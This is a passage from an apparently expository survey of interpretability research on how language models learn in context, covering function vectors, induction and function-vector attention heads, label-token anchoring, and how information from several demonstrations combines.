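Todd and colleagues began by averaging GPT-J's running vector at the last token of many prompts that asked for antonyms. They added this average at the same layer while the model read a new word with no demonstrations. At layer 12, the model then produced the opposite word 24.3 per cent of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads responsible. One head at a time, they patched its average output from valid prompts into runs on prompts with shuffled labels. They then ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, averaged over many tasks. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of best heads and $\bar a^{\,t}$ for a head's average output on task $t$, the sum of these outputs is the task's function vector:

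$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

For GPT-J, $\mathcal{A}$ contained 10 of the 448 heads, mostly in early-middle layers. From the last position, these heads attended mainly to the demonstrations' outputs, such as "Paris" and "Berlin".

Todd and colleagues then added the function vector about a third of the way through each model. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six tasks, including naming capitals and translating words into French:

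| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled labels | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures cover only inputs the model had answered correctly when given ten valid demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

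The vector had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that later computation is still needed to turn "name the capital" and "Italy" into "Rome". Multiplied by the unembedding matrix, the vector for capitals favoured "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", so it partly encodes what kind of word should come next. The vectors also contain other information. When Todd and colleagues built a substitute vector that favoured the same 100 words as the antonym vector, GPT-J's accuracy was 4.8 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original.

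Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole running vector instead of selected heads. They read it in a middle layer at the last arrow of the prompt, with a dummy input such as "Plum" before the arrow so that the vector held no information about the real test input. They then patched it into a prompt containing only the real input and an arrow. Across 18 simple tasks, seven models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of their normal few-shot accuracy. With neither demonstrations nor the vector, they kept 10 to 20 per cent.

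Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt with demonstrations of another. The model could still attend to the demonstrations, but its output mostly matched the vector's task. When the demonstrations put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that added "-ing", the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the vector's task 77 and 78 per cent of the time.

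### Two scores for every head

Function-vector heads and induction heads both attend to earlier outputs, so they could be the same heads. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

- **Induction score.** The head's prefix-matching score, averaged over 1,000 repeated sequences of 50 random tokens.
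- **Function-vector score.** The head's average effect in Todd and colleagues' patching test.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores. In the other five, 5 to 15 per cent of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads, which would be one to three heads out of about 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. The top 2 per cent of the smallest model is a single head, so a lack of overlap there means little. Induction heads were mostly in early-middle layers, and function-vector heads were slightly deeper.

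The two scores are nevertheless correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score. Disabling a large group of induction heads therefore also disables some function-vector heads.

### Disabling each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1 and 20 per cent of each model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

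The first experiment did not account for heads that belonged to both groups. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, which lowered it more than disabling random heads. As more heads were disabled, the effects of the two kinds converged, but the two groups also had more heads in common.

They then repeated the experiment, but left the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads intact when disabling induction heads, and the top 2 per cent of induction heads intact when disabling function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads now lowered accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still lowered it considerably. The difference between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model they were about equal.

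The comparison favors function-vector heads because their score measures how much a head helps on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures only attention on random text. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage, but 15 of the 19 test tasks came from the same collection as the scoring tasks or were variants of them. The advantage can't explain why disabling induction heads had so little effect, which is the more surprising result.

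The exclusions don't completely separate the two mechanisms. A function-vector head at the 93rd percentile for induction score is outside the top 2 per cent, so it counted as a non-induction head even though it may do some matching.

Disabling a group of heads can also have little effect because large effects within the group cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models on prompts in which a hidden rule assigned "A" or "B" to pairs of digits. Some of the heads that responded to the demonstrated rule supported the right label, while others suppressed it. In the 410-million-parameter model, on one family of rules, disabling the supporting heads lowered the right label's log-probability advantage by 0.25, disabling the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and disabling both left it almost unchanged. Disabling only the suppressing heads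 raised accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent, though neither figure is far above chance.

Induction heads can also be a mixture of helpful and harmful heads. In Şahin and colleagues' normally trained model, two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the correct token in a copying test. Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads as a group, so some of the near-zero effect could come from the two kinds cancelling out.

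### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Yin and Steinhardt also repeated the ablations using Olsson and colleagues' 2022 measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads now did more damage than disabling function-vector heads, though the difference was smaller in larger models. In the smallest models, disabling either kind did not clearly do more damage than disabling random heads.

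This reversal makes sense because ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so by the 500th token a model has many earlier phrases to draw on, which induction heads are good at copying. A few-shot prompt that asks for Italy's capital contains no earlier "Rome" to copy. Researchers who measure loss on later tokens will therefore tend to conclude that induction heads drive in-context learning, while those who measure few-shot accuracy will tend to credit function-vector heads.

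When Şahin and colleagues calculated the older measure only at positions where copying could not supply the right token, its sudden jump during normal training disappeared.

Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure was the most important reason earlier work emphasised induction heads, ahead of the overlap between the two kinds of head and the use of small models. That choice doesn't explain the large effects Crosbie and Shutova found when they disabled induction heads in Llama-3-8B, because they also measured few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt attribute results like these to heads with the properties of both kinds. The tasks probably also matter, since recognising a repeated pair of letters, unlike naming a capital, requires token matching.

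Duplicating layers during training can also shift the balance towards induction heads. In the model that Kapl and colleagues deepened this way, most of the strong induction heads came from heads that had already behaved as induction heads in the early, shallower model. Function-vector heads were still important.

### How function-vector heads develop

Yin and Steinhardt tracked both scores across eight training checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training.

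Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

They offer two interpretations. In the one they favour, a model first learns induction, which is simpler, and some of its induction heads then switch to the function-vector mechanism, which works better on few-shot tasks. This interpretation doesn't explain function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

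Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores may fall because their attention serves several purposes. Yin and Steinhardt think this fits poorly with their ablations, in which disabling function-vector heads that weren't among the top induction heads still hurt performance a lot. The ablations don't rule it out, though, because those heads may still have had fairly high induction scores.

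Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads formed. Function-vector heads therefore can't explain the first gains, and induction may have contributed to them.

Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to test whether they are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. Şahin and colleagues did something close to this by leaving copyable tokens out of the training loss. In their normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the modified model. Function-vector heads developed in the modified model anyway, and tasks that call for new answers still depended on them. Models can therefore form function-vector heads without first forming many strong induction heads. However, some prefix matching remained, so individual heads could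 still have passed through a weaker induction stage.

### Inferring "add one" from the demonstrations

Copying a token and applying a rule can involve similar circuits. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters sums that were all wrong by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". All six became better at giving the off-by-one answer as the number of demonstrations grew. That answer never appeared among the earlier results, so the models could not copy it.

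To find the heads involved, the researchers used path patching, which limits a patch's effect to chosen routes through the model. They compared runs on off-by-one sums with runs on ordinary ones. In Gemma-2-9B, they found three groups of heads, which they believe work as follows:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=3", early layers prepare the ordinary answer, 2. At the "3", previous-token heads look back at the "=" and register the mismatch.
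2. At the final "=", function induction heads attend to the earlier results and bring forward the rule "+1".
3. Heads in the last two layers combine this rule with the ordinary sum, 6, to give 7.

The structure resembles an ordinary induction circuit, except that it transfers the difference between the expected and the actual result instead of a token.

With 16 demonstrations, Gemma answered 86 per cent of the off-by-one problems correctly. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those heads' outputs on ordinary sums, Gemma gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

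No single head carried the whole "+1" rule. The researchers added each head's output to prompts such as "2=2, 3=" and recorded which digits became more likely. One head promoted the next digit up, another suppressed the original digit, and a third promoted all larger digits. The combined output of nine heads raised the logit of the next digit up.

The same six heads also contributed when the demonstrations added two, moved multiple-choice answers along by one letter, or shifted letters in a cipher. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model kept some ability on both letter tasks, so other components must also have contributed to those tasks.

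### Matching roles instead of words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a still more abstract rule. Each prompt contained two examples of three random words each, in which the third word repeated either the first or the second, followed by a third example with its last word missing. After "cup sky cup" and "oak jam oak", the correct answer to "fox pen" is "fox". Llama 3 70B completed 95 per cent of these prompts correctly.

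The proposed circuit has three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark the last word of each demonstration as a repeat of its first or second word. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt use these marks to predict whether the next word should repeat the first or second word of the incomplete example. In later layers, retrieval heads find that word.

Their patching test separates the role from the word. Compare these two prompts, shortened here to one demonstration each:

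| Prompt | Rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| cup sky cup, fox pen | Repeat the first word | fox |
| sky cup cup, pen fox | Repeat the second word | fox |

The right answer for both prompts is "fox". If a head carries the word "fox", copying its output from the lower prompt into the upper one should change nothing. If it carries the rule "repeat the second word", the upper prompt's answer should change to "pen". Patching the symbolic induction heads in this way pushed the model towards "pen".

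The researchers also disabled the highest-scoring heads from each stage in turn, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled low-scoring heads instead, the probability reached zero only after they had disabled nearly all the model's heads. These ablations used only 20 prompts.

### Why the studies disagree about overlap

Ye, Jia and Ren found no overlap between function induction heads and function-vector heads. In Llama 2 7B, their function induction heads were in the last three of 32 layers, while the ten strongest function-vector heads from Todd and colleagues' work were in layers 9 to 16. Yang, Campbell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between symbolic induction scores and function-vector scores, and concluded that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. The correlation with ordinary induction scores was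 only 0.13. Ordinary induction heads don't seem to perform this task, although Olsson and colleagues had suggested that they could also match abstract patterns.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers identified function-vector heads. Yang, Campbell and colleagues calculated both scores on the same word-repetition task. Both scores therefore measure how strongly a head's output at the last position affects the use of the same rule, so a high correlation is unsurprising. Ye, Jia and Ren compared heads found on off-by-one sums with heads found on other tasks, most of which take a single step. A head that matters only for the second step of a calculation would score low on those tasks. Ye, Jia and Ren regard function induction heads as a late-layer version of the function-vector mechanism.

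*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested the link on the word-repetition task by extracting a function vector for each rule from Gemma 2-2B and adding it, multiplied by 25, to prompts without demonstrations. Accuracy on the "repeat the first word" rule rose from 1 to 86 per cent. Disabling the retrieval heads cut this to 13 per cent, while disabling the symbolic induction heads cut it to 65 per cent. For the "repeat the second word" rule, disabling the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can therefore largely replace the output of the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word. The vector was much stronger than normal, so these results may not reflect what happens in an ordinary prompt.

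### Replacing every demonstration

If demonstrations act through a representation of the task, none of them has to contain the answer. Replacing all three pairs in the capital prompt with "Spain → Madrid", "Egypt → Cairo" and "Peru → Lima" should hardly change the probability of "Rome".

In the prompt that pairs countries with numbers, the same replacement would remove the answer for Italy. Replacing the whole set can therefore distinguish the two kinds of prompt even when every leave-one-out effect is near zero, which would happen if "Italy → 7" appeared twice.

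Two results support the prediction for capitals. Todd and colleagues' function vector is an average over prompts with different demonstrations, which should cancel out most of what is specific to any one demonstration, yet the vector still works. Hendel and colleagues created 50 vectors for each task from different demonstrations and dummy inputs, and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

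Wessel tested the prediction more directly by copying the output of symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten demonstrations into a prompt with one. For the "repeat the first word" rule, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B from 60 to 83 per cent, whether or not the two prompts shared any words. Copying between prompts with no shared words produced only 69 per cent of the full gain in Gemma 2-2B and 52 per cent in Qwen 3-4B, so the heads in these two models also carry some information about particular words.

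For prompts like the capital one, an attribution score that identifies "France → Paris" as the source of "Rome" would be misleading, because the pair helped identify the task and another country and its capital would have worked as well. A large attention weight on "Paris" should also not count as evidence that the model took its answer from there, since function-vector heads attend to the demonstrations' outputs when identifying the task.

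The prediction holds only if the new demonstrations identify the task as clearly as the old ones. In the add-or-multiply prompts, replacing "vvv → vvvvv" with a line that fits both rules would make the task ambiguous. Averaging over many prompts hides such differences, so *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) calculates a separate function vector for each prompt.

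## Tracing the route from the examples to the answer

Function vectors appear at the last position of the prompt, but their information comes from the demonstrations. Along the way, it could collect at the label tokens, which are the demonstrations' outputs, such as "Paris" in "France → Paris". Because models only attend backwards, the label token is the first position with access to both halves of a pair. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed that information reaches the answer in two steps. In early layers, each label token gathers information from the text before it. In later layers, the last position gathers information from the label tokens, which the model uses to predict the answer.

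### Label tokens as gathering points

Wang and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL, using four text-classification tasks and one demonstration per class. They began with a saliency score, which multiplies each attention weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight:

$$I_l = \left| \sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}} \right|$$

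Here $A_{h,l}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The entry $I_l(i,j)$ estimates how much the answer depends on the information that flows from position $j$ to position $i$. Like input times gradient, it is a first-order estimate of how the loss would change if the attention weight were set to zero.

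In GPT2-XL's early layers, attention from the label tokens to the text before them had high scores, while attention from the last position to the label tokens had low scores. In later layers, attention from the last position to the label tokens had the highest scores.

The researchers then blocked all attention from the label tokens to earlier text. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the models' outputs considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers, or blocking attention from randomly chosen non-label words instead, had almost no effect.

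This block also cut the label tokens off from format words such as "Answer:", so it doesn't show that the label tokens gather the content of the demonstrations. In one example about a news article, the most probable next words were normally "World", "Technology" and "Politics". With the block applied in early layers, they became a line break, "The" and "Google", although "World" was still the most probable of the four permitted labels. In this case, the model had mainly lost the information that a label should come next.

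A compression test gives better evidence about what information the vectors contain. Wang and colleagues processed the demonstrations once, stored the vectors at the label tokens and format words, and discarded everything else. GPT-J averaged 55.6 per cent accuracy using only these vectors from the demonstrations, compared with 56.8 per cent using the full demonstrations. When the prompt contained the same label and format words as plain text instead, accuracy was 40.8 per cent. The vectors must therefore hold information from the discarded text.

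This information also collects in words other than the label tokens. The researchers tried 20 random sets of other words in place of the label tokens, and the best set reached 52.3 per cent. The label tokens' vectors were also not enough on their own. Without the format words' vectors, the model favoured common words such as "the" over the labels.

The evidence for the second step is observational. In later layers, attention from the last position to each label token predicted the model's answer with a score near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with Han and colleagues' voting heads, this attention could result from an answer that earlier layers had already formed.

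### Reading content through other tokens

In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked which tokens besides the labels the model reads when it answers. They divided these tokens in the demonstrations into template tokens (such as "Article:" and "Answer:"), stopwords (including punctuation) and content words. After the model had processed the whole prompt, they blocked the test input's attention to one or two of these kinds. They always left the label tokens visible, so the experiment measures what the other tokens add.

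Blocking attention to the content words lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.8 points in five models of 3 to 33 billion parameters. Deleting the words from the prompt, rather than blocking attention to them, lowered accuracy by a further 5.5 to 17.9 points in four models. The content of a demonstration therefore influences the answer mostly through other tokens whose representations already include information from it. Some of the further drop may instead occur because a demonstration without its content words is strange text, little more than punctuation and a label.

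Bai and colleagues conclude that template tokens matter most, because blocking them lowered accuracy by 23 to 34 points. These figures are doubtful because almost all the accuracies listed for blocking template tokens alone are identical to those for blocking template tokens and stopwords together. They match on all four tasks shown for three of the five models, and on three of the four tasks for the other two. The large drop may therefore come from blocking both kinds of token.

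The results for a sixth model, Gemma 3 4B, do not have this problem. Its average accuracy was 81.4 per cent with template tokens blocked, 86.0 with stopwords blocked and 18.0 with both blocked. Apparently, either kind of token can largely replace the other, as with two interchangeable demonstrations.

### A circuit for classification

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, turned the two-step idea into a more specific circuit for text classification. If a demonstration consists of a film review, the word "Sentiment:" and a label, the circuit works as follows:

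1. **Encode.** The vector at the colon gathers a summary of the review.
2. **Merge.** The label token copies this summary from the colon, so its vector represents both the review and the label.
3. **Retrieve and copy.** The colon at the end of the prompt attends to label tokens whose stored reviews resemble the test review, and copies their labels.

This is an induction circuit that matches by meaning instead of by identical tokens, which makes it a form of kernel regression.

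Simple classifiers trained on the models' vectors found the expected information in the expected places. The heads that copy from the colon to the label worked the same way when the label was wrong. But more than half of the heads that attended strongly to label tokens at the last step did not favour the correct ones. Cho and colleagues think these unselective heads copy labels almost at random, which would explain why models tend to favour labels that are frequent in the prompt.

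To test the circuit causally, the researchers cut the attention links for each step in Llama 3 8B, using four demonstrations. The model's accuracy was 68.6 per cent with demonstrations and 50.7 per cent without them. The table shows the change in points when they cut the links in every layer:

| Links cut | Change in accuracy | Same number of random links cut |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −30.6 | −1.6 |
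| Test text to the last colon | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Colon to label token | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Label tokens to the last colon | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Every cut did more damage than its control, so the links matter. But preventing the last position from attending to any label token removes only 10.2 of the 17.9 points of accuracy that the demonstrations add, so more than 40 per cent of the benefit must be able to reach the answer by another route. Cho and colleagues suggest that the last colon may attend to earlier colons, where the model has already predicted a label for each demonstration.

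The small loss from cutting the merge step also suggests that label tokens can get information about the text without the colon. Cutting the text off from the colons in the demonstrations caused a 30.6-point loss, much larger than the loss from leaving the demonstrations out, so that cut must have disrupted the model in some way beyond removing useful information.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024) gave a similar account in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, using sentences with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". In Llama-7B and GPT-J, they found six heads per model that promote "foo" and six that promote "bar". Disabling the six heads that promote the correct label lowered average accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 per cent.

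This drop exaggerates the loss of ability, because disabling either group mostly pushes the model towards the other label. With the "foo" heads disabled, Llama-7B got almost every "foo" sentence wrong but 99.2 per cent of the "bar" sentences right. On an equal mix of the two, it would score about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

### Testing whether a route is sufficient

Cutting a route and seeing damage shows that the model uses the route, but not that the route is enough on its own. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is enough by cutting everything else in Gemma-2 2B. The paper used five tasks that the model does well: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport.

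They treated the prompt as a graph. Each input, output and separator is a node, however many tokens it has. An edge from one node to a later one represents all the attention that the later position pays to the earlier one, across every layer and head. In the capital prompt, the edge from "Paris" to the last arrow covers everything that the last arrow can read directly at "Paris". (The experiments used tabs where these examples have arrows.)

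To cut an edge, the researchers first ran the model on a corrupted prompt. It had random words in place of the countries and capitals but kept the separators and the number of tokens in each position. To cut the edge from "Paris" to the last arrow, they then did the following:

- When the last arrow attends to "Paris", it gets the key and value vectors from the corrupted run.
- When any other position, such as "Berlin", attends to "Paris", it gets the normal vectors.
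- The query vector at the last arrow stays as it was.

The last arrow can still receive the information that some word fills that position in a familiar format, but not which word it is. This intervention is narrower than blocking attention, which also removes the information about format.

The researchers first kept only what they call the parallel route. It has edges from each input to its own output, from each output to the last separator, and from the test input to the last separator. On this route, the model processes each demonstration without information about the others and combines the results only at the end. Wang et al. and Cho et al. had proposed essentially the same route.

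If the parallel route was not enough, the researchers added edges between demonstrations. The table shows accuracy in per cent with ten demonstrations:

| Task | Full model | Parallel route only | With edges between demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 96 | – |
| Past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| Athlete to sport | 91 | 80 | 87 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 41 | 80 |
| Capitalising | 99 | 55 | 97 |

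The parallel route kept at least 85 per cent of the full model's accuracy on three tasks but less than 60 per cent on capitalising and naming capitals. With the additional edges, the model kept at least 90 per cent on every task. For most tasks, connecting each input to the next input and each output to the next output was enough. Capitalising needed edges from each output to all later outputs.

Bakalova and colleagues call this exchange of information between demonstrations "contextualization". They found that it happens mostly in the lower half of the layers. The middle and upper layers then collect the results at the last position, partly through function-vector heads.

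Each accuracy comes from 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the gaps on capitals and capitalising are far too large to be chance. The researchers chose the edges by their effect on the 2-billion-parameter model, and the same edges preserved at least 90 per cent of full accuracy with ten demonstrations in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

Model size affected the two difficult tasks differently. For capitals, the parallel route alone scored 78 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter model and 80 per cent in the largest, close to the full models' 90 and 89 per cent. For capitalising, it scored only 16 and 34 per cent, although both full models scored 100 per cent.

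These edges are sufficient, but others could also work. On the capital task, adding edges from outputs to later inputs helped as much as connecting the inputs to each other. The researchers chose the connections between inputs because those create fewer possible paths, which makes the graph easier to interpret.

The separators seem much less important here than in the experiments on classification. With ten demonstrations, cutting every edge that involved an earlier separator lowered accuracy by at most 8 points. Much of the difference may come from the method. The corrupted prompts contain the same separators as the real ones, so the model can still use them to recognise the format, whereas blocking attention, as Bai and colleagues did, removes that signal too. The choice of separator may also matter, since a tab carries less meaning than "Sentiment:".

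### What each edge carries

Next, Bakalova and colleagues asked what kind of information passes along each edge. In place of random words, they used prompts that changed only one aspect of the demonstrations. For "France → Paris", the main replacements would look like this:

| Replacement | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random output | France → teapot | The input |
| Mismatched output | France → Cairo | The kinds of words |
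| Another valid pair | Peru → Lima | The task |

They patched the edges from the outputs to the last separator with vectors from these prompts. Vectors from other valid pairs did no harm, even when the edges between demonstrations also carried vectors from a different valid prompt. The edges to the separator therefore carry the task, and the answer doesn't depend on which countries and capitals the vectors came from. This is more direct evidence that the model uses a general description of the task in an ordinary prompt. The success of function vectors shows only that such a description can produce the answer.

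Mismatched pairs made the model fail on four of the five tasks, so the edges must carry the relationship between input and output as well as the kinds of words. The model often still produced the right kind of word, such as a past-tense verb. With random outputs, it was more likely to copy a word from the prompt.

The exception was naming athletes' sports, where the model kept more than 90 per cent of its accuracy with mismatched pairs. Pairs of athletes and sports, even wrong ones, are enough to identify the task, and the model has already learned each athlete's sport in training. This may explain why random labels lower accuracy so little in some of Min and colleagues' experiments.

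The edges between demonstrations mostly carry information about what kinds of words the demonstrations contain. On the capital task, patching the edges between outputs hurt performance only when the replacement words were not capitals. Similarly, the edges between inputs mattered only for showing that the inputs were countries. For example, "Georgia" could be a country or an American state, and a list of countries before it helps the model determine which is meant.

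In the capitalisation task, the edges between outputs sometimes mattered more. With three demonstrations, accuracy was 89 per cent on the selected edges. Patching the edges between outputs with mismatched capitalised words lowered it to 81 per cent, and using random words lowered it to 56 per cent. With ten demonstrations, patching lowered accuracy only when the words were uncapitalised.

The information that the inputs are countries reaches the answer in two ways. It affects the vectors at later capitals, which the last separator then reads, and it affects the vector at the test input. Patching the edge from the test input to the last separator so that it no longer reflected the earlier countries reduced accuracy with three demonstrations from 79 to 58 per cent. Patching the edges from the capitals in the same way reduced it from 79 to 70 per cent.

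"France" can therefore help the model recognise "Italy" as a country, an influence that attention weights at the last position don't show.

Small transformers trained to do linear regression also benefit from such connections. Bakalova and colleagues trained models of 4 to 12 layers with some attention links missing. Among the shallower models, those with only the parallel route made much larger errors than those with all the links, and connecting the outputs to each other removed all or nearly all of the difference. Plain kernel regression has no such step, because it compares each demonstration only with the test input.

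### Demonstrations that fit two tasks

Contextualization matters more when some demonstrations are ambiguous. A verb like "put" has the same form in the present and the past, so "put → put" could demonstrate either changing a verb to the past tense or copying it. Bakalova and colleagues made prompts of ten demonstrations, of which seven were ambiguous in this way and three were unambiguous, such as "give → gave".

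The full model still gave the past tense 95 per cent of the time. On the parallel route alone, accuracy was 93 per cent with no ambiguous demonstrations, 80 per cent with five and 56 per cent with seven. Most of the errors were copies of the test verb. Connecting neighbouring inputs and outputs raised accuracy with seven ambiguous demonstrations only to 68 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent required a larger set of edges, including some that involved separators.

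Contextualization could help in two ways. The ambiguous demonstrations might pick up the past-tense rule from the others, so that "put → put" no longer counts as evidence for copying. Or the unambiguous demonstrations might change in response to the ambiguous ones and so outweigh them.

To find out which, the researchers took the larger set of edges and replaced what the last position reads at one group of demonstrations. The replacements came from prompts in which all the demonstrations were ambiguous or none were. Accuracy without any replacement was 90 per cent, and the table shows it after each replacement:

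| Demonstrations replaced | From an all-ambiguous prompt | From an all-unambiguous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ambiguous ones | 90 | 94 |
| The three unambiguous ones | 2 | 46 |

Replacing the ambiguous demonstrations made little difference, so the model doesn't need them to pick up the past-tense rule. The 2 per cent is unsurprising, because that replacement removes all the clear evidence for the past tense. The 46 per cent is more informative, because those replacements still came from clear past-tense pairs, but in a prompt with no ambiguous pairs, and accuracy fell by about half. The vector at "gave" must therefore contain something that depends on the ambiguous demonstrations before it and helps override them. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a later paper by the same group, reports that contextualization directs more attention to unambiguous demonstrations.

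### Does the model look for similar examples?

In the circuit proposed by Cho and colleagues, the last position finds demonstrations that resemble the test input and copies their labels. If Gemma-2 2B named capitals this way, disturbing the match between the test input and the demonstrations should lower its accuracy. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by replacing the keys at the outputs, or the query at the last separator, with those from other valid prompts for the same task. Accuracy barely changed on any of the five tasks. On capitals, for example, it went from 80 to 81 per cent whether they replaced the keys or the query.

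They conclude that the model does not direct its attention by similarity on these tasks, but the experiment shows only that the correct answer doesn't depend on finding similar examples, as it would if the model simply copied outputs. Every demonstration in a capital prompt shows the same task, so the last position can get what it needs from any of them. The model might still attend more to countries that resemble Italy, but changing this preference would have little effect on accuracy.

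In classification with arbitrary labels, the answer is one of the labels already in the prompt. If some sentences are labeled "foo" and others "bar", the last position has to get the label that goes with sentences like the test input. A demonstration's similarity to the test input is therefore useful in a way that it isn't for naming capitals.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, compared the two kinds of task directly in LLaMA-7B. In the classification task, the model had to answer 1 for strings longer than five characters and 0 for shorter ones. The researchers patched vectors from a normal prompt into a prompt with uninformative demonstrations.

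For naming capitals, patching the vector at the last position restored normal performance, as long as the original prompt had at least three demonstrations. For string length, the same method gave results near chance, and patching the vectors at all the demonstrations' answers worked better. When the strings contained only "a" and "b", accuracy was 78 per cent with normal demonstrations, 57 per cent with the patched last vector and 66 per cent with the patched answer vectors. Information about string length therefore seems to stay spread across the demonstrations, although these patches recovered only part of the model's ability.

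The most detailed causal evidence for label copying comes from Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on sentences with two arbitrary labels. They measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats, and separated the roles of the key and value vectors at the label tokens:

- **Exchanging the labels.** Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reverses the correct answer. In Qwen3-4B, patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86 per cent of this effect.
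- **Changing a sentence's class.** Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, while keeping its label, lowered the difference by 2.87 nats. Patching only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 of this.
- **Keeping the class.** Replacing the sentence with another from the same class changed the difference by only 0.08 nats.

The value at a label token therefore encodes the label, and the key encodes the class of the preceding sentence. About 90 heads in the upper layers compare the keys with the class of the test sentence and copy the labels whose keys match. In Qwen3-4B, 20 of these heads accounted for about 60 per cent of the effect of changing a sentence's class.

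This is compatible with the results for Gemma-2 2B. In both experiments, replacing a demonstration with an equivalent one made almost no difference. But in a classification prompt, two sentences are equivalent only if they belong to the same class, whereas all country-capital pairs are equivalent when the task is to name capitals. The heads that Gao and Gao describe also match whole classes, so their attention measures similarity more coarsely than a detailed comparison of two sentences would.

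Even here, the demonstrations don't act independently. Accuracy was about 20 per cent with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two and 96 per cent with six. It could fall below 50 per cent because the models can answer with words that aren't labels. Gao and Gao traced this pattern to a signal at the last position that indicates whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice. In Qwen3-4B, when no label repeats, the copying heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. When one label repeats, the model can retrieve even a label that appears only once, so one demonstration can enable another to influence the answer.

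When the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", their meanings account for much of the model's preference for the correct label. Gao and Gao separated this effect from that of the demonstrations by comparing normal labels with swapped ones. In Qwen3-4B, the demonstrations contributed 2.87 nats to the preference and the meanings contributed 2.52. Most of the effect of meaning came from outside the heads that copy labels. Gao and Gao limit their account to classifying short sentences into two classes with at most twelve demonstrations.

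## How the contributions of several examples add up

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* found that the function vector at the last position is approximately a weighted sum of vectors, one from each demonstration. The model could have relied on one demonstration and ignored the rest, or built something from the whole set that no single demonstration contains.

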